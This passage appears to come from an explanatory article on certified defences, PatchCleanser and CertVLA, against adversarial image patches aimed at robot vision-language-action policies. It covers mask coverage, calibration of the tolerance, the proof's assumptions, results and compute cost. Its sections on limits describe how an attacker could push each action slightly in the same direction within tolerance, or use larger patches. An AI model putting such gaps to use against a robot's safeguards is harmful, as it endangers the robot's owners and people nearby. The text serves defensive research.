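Seferis and colleagues also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough, with little loss. At OpenVLA's speed of six runs per second, one decision would take more than four and a half hours with 100,000 copies and 17 seconds with 100. Their work covers robots only where the model chooses from a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-forward".

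Patches need another approach. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, uses a set of masks arranged so that any patch up to a given size fits under at least one of them. The classifier labels the picture under each mask, and then under each pair of masks. Suppose it gets every pair right on the clean picture, and mask 5 covers the attacker's patch. Mask 5 removes the patch, so the label stays right whichever second mask the program adds. Under a mask that misses the patch, the label may be wrong, but adding mask 5 restores the right one, so a wrong label is never unanimous and the program can detect it from the disagreement.

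Neither method can be applied directly to a robot. Both depend on labels that match exactly, but OpenVLA-OFT outputs 56 numbers for each chunk of eight actions, and two slightly different pictures will almost never produce the same 56 numbers. The certificate also covers only one picture, not closed-loop control.

### How CertVLA certifies a movement

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, tackled both problems in August 2026. Their method assumes that the attacker can put any pixels at all into one region of each camera's picture, up to a fixed size, and can move the region between decisions. Square masks cover every such region if

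P ≤ M − s + 1

where P is the largest patch side, M is the side of a mask and s is the distance from one mask to the next, all in pixels. Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 apart cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

At each decision, the program covers part of the picture with mask i and runs the policy, which gives an action chunk A_i. It then adds a second mask j, trying each in turn, to get chunks A_ij. If all of them are close enough to A_i, the robot carries out A_i and the decision counts as certified. As soon as one is too far from A_i, the program moves on to the next mask i. If no mask passes, the robot carries out the least bad candidate without a certificate.

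The two chunks need only be close, whereas PatchCleanser requires an exact match. The distance d(A_ij, A_i) is the average difference between the chunks, with each difference divided by the largest one possible given the value in A_i. If a coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and its value is 0.2 in A_i and 0.5 in A_ij, the difference is 0.3 out of a possible 1.2, or 0.25. Some pairs of masks disturb the policy more than others, for instance when they hide the gripper, so the program divides each distance by Q_ij, a value that the same pair's distance exceeds only 5% of the time in clean runs. The result is z_ij.

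The remaining question is how large z may be, and Lu and colleagues answer it with whole episodes, not single pictures. They give each clean calibration episode the score

S = max over decisions ( min over i ( max over j z_ij ) )

For each decision, the score S uses the first mask whose largest disagreement is smallest. S is the largest of these disagreements over the episode. If the best masks give 0.8 at one decision and 1.3 at another, S is 1.3, the smallest tolerance that would let every decision pass. The final tolerance τ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when the n calibration scores are in ascending order. A new clean episode then passes with probability at least 1 − α, provided it is statistically like the calibration episodes.

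Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their main tests. With 99 calibration episodes, τ would be the 50th score, the median. The guarantee for unattacked runs is therefore modest, since up to half of them may not receive a certificate. A lower α would let more runs pass, but it would also allow larger differences between actions, so each certificate would guarantee less.

If the scores are all different and the new runs resemble the calibration runs, about half of clean runs should fail certification. Yet in the tests with OpenVLA-OFT, 94% of attacked runs succeeded with a certificate. The test runs must have been much easier to certify than the calibration runs, so the assumption behind the clean-run guarantee does not seem to hold in these tests.

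### What CertVLA proves and what it assumes

The proof for a single decision relies on the masks alone and not on α or the calibration. Some mask j* completely covers the patch, so the picture under masks i and j* is the same with or without the attack:

M_j*(M_i(attacked picture)) = M_j*(M_i(clean picture))

The robot carries out a certified A_i only if it is within tolerance of every A_ij. One of those is A_ij*, which the attacker cannot influence, so the action is close to one the policy would have produced with the patch erased. This holds for any pattern, including one optimised against CertVLA, and does not require knowing which mask covered the patch.

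An episode is certified only if every decision in it is certified. The certificate then guarantees that each action was within tolerance of a patch-free prediction from the position the arm had actually reached. It doesn't limit how far the whole run can depart from the one the robot would have had without the attack, so an attacker might push each action slightly in the same direction, within tolerance, making the arm drift slowly.

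To conclude from this that the robot will finish its task, Lu and colleagues assume what they call dual-mask rollout correctness, meaning that every run whose actions all stay within tolerance of such predictions reaches the goal. This assumption replaces premise 5 in the transfer argument and is nearly as strong as the conclusion that a robot's owner wants. A certified run that failed would disprove it, but the published "certified success" rate can't reveal such runs because it counts only certified runs that succeeded.

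CertVLA certifies runs as they happen, so its share of certified runs applies only to the particular patches that the researchers used. Another patch could make more decisions fail the check, and the robot would then act without a certificate. Under every attack, CertVLA guarantees only that certified runs consist of actions within tolerance. PatchCleanser instead checks clean pictures in advance, so the share it certifies holds against every patch of the permitted size.

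The size limit applies to the patch as the camera records it, so a small sticker can exceed it when the wrist camera comes close. Many patches used to attack robots are 50 by 50 pixels, and the patterned tablecloths fill much more of the view. When Lu and colleagues raised the limit, both success and certified success fell.

### Results and the cost of each decision

Lu and colleagues tested four policies on LIBERO with patches and with objects that had an adversarial texture. For OpenVLA, they had changed the weights by fine-tuning the model on double-masked pictures.

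| Policy | Patches: success | Patches: certified success | Textures: success | Textures: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well under patch attacks as with no attack, and every successful run received a certificate. The worst results came from texture attacks on the Long suite, where OpenVLA-OFT completed 40% of tasks.

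In ten trials per condition on a real arm, π0.5 picked up and placed an object 90% of the time without a patch and 40% of the time with one. CertVLA raised the success rate under attack to 60%, and 30% of trials succeeded with a certificate. The increase from four successes to six could easily be chance, so the test shows that CertVLA can run on hardware but not that it helps.

The checks take a lot of computation. Lu and colleagues use 64 masks in some tests. With that many, the program first runs the policy once on the full picture. If the first mask passes, it needs one more run for A_1 and 64 for the second masks, or 66 in all. If every mask fails only at its last check, it needs 1 + 64 × 65 = 4,161 runs. At six runs per second, a decision takes 11 seconds at best and nearly 12 minutes at worst. OpenVLA-OFT runs faster than the original OpenVLA, and several graphics cards could share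 the work. But even a tenfold speed-up would leave the best case at about a second, and OpenVLA-OFT needs a new decision every 0.4 seconds to keep moving in LIBERO.
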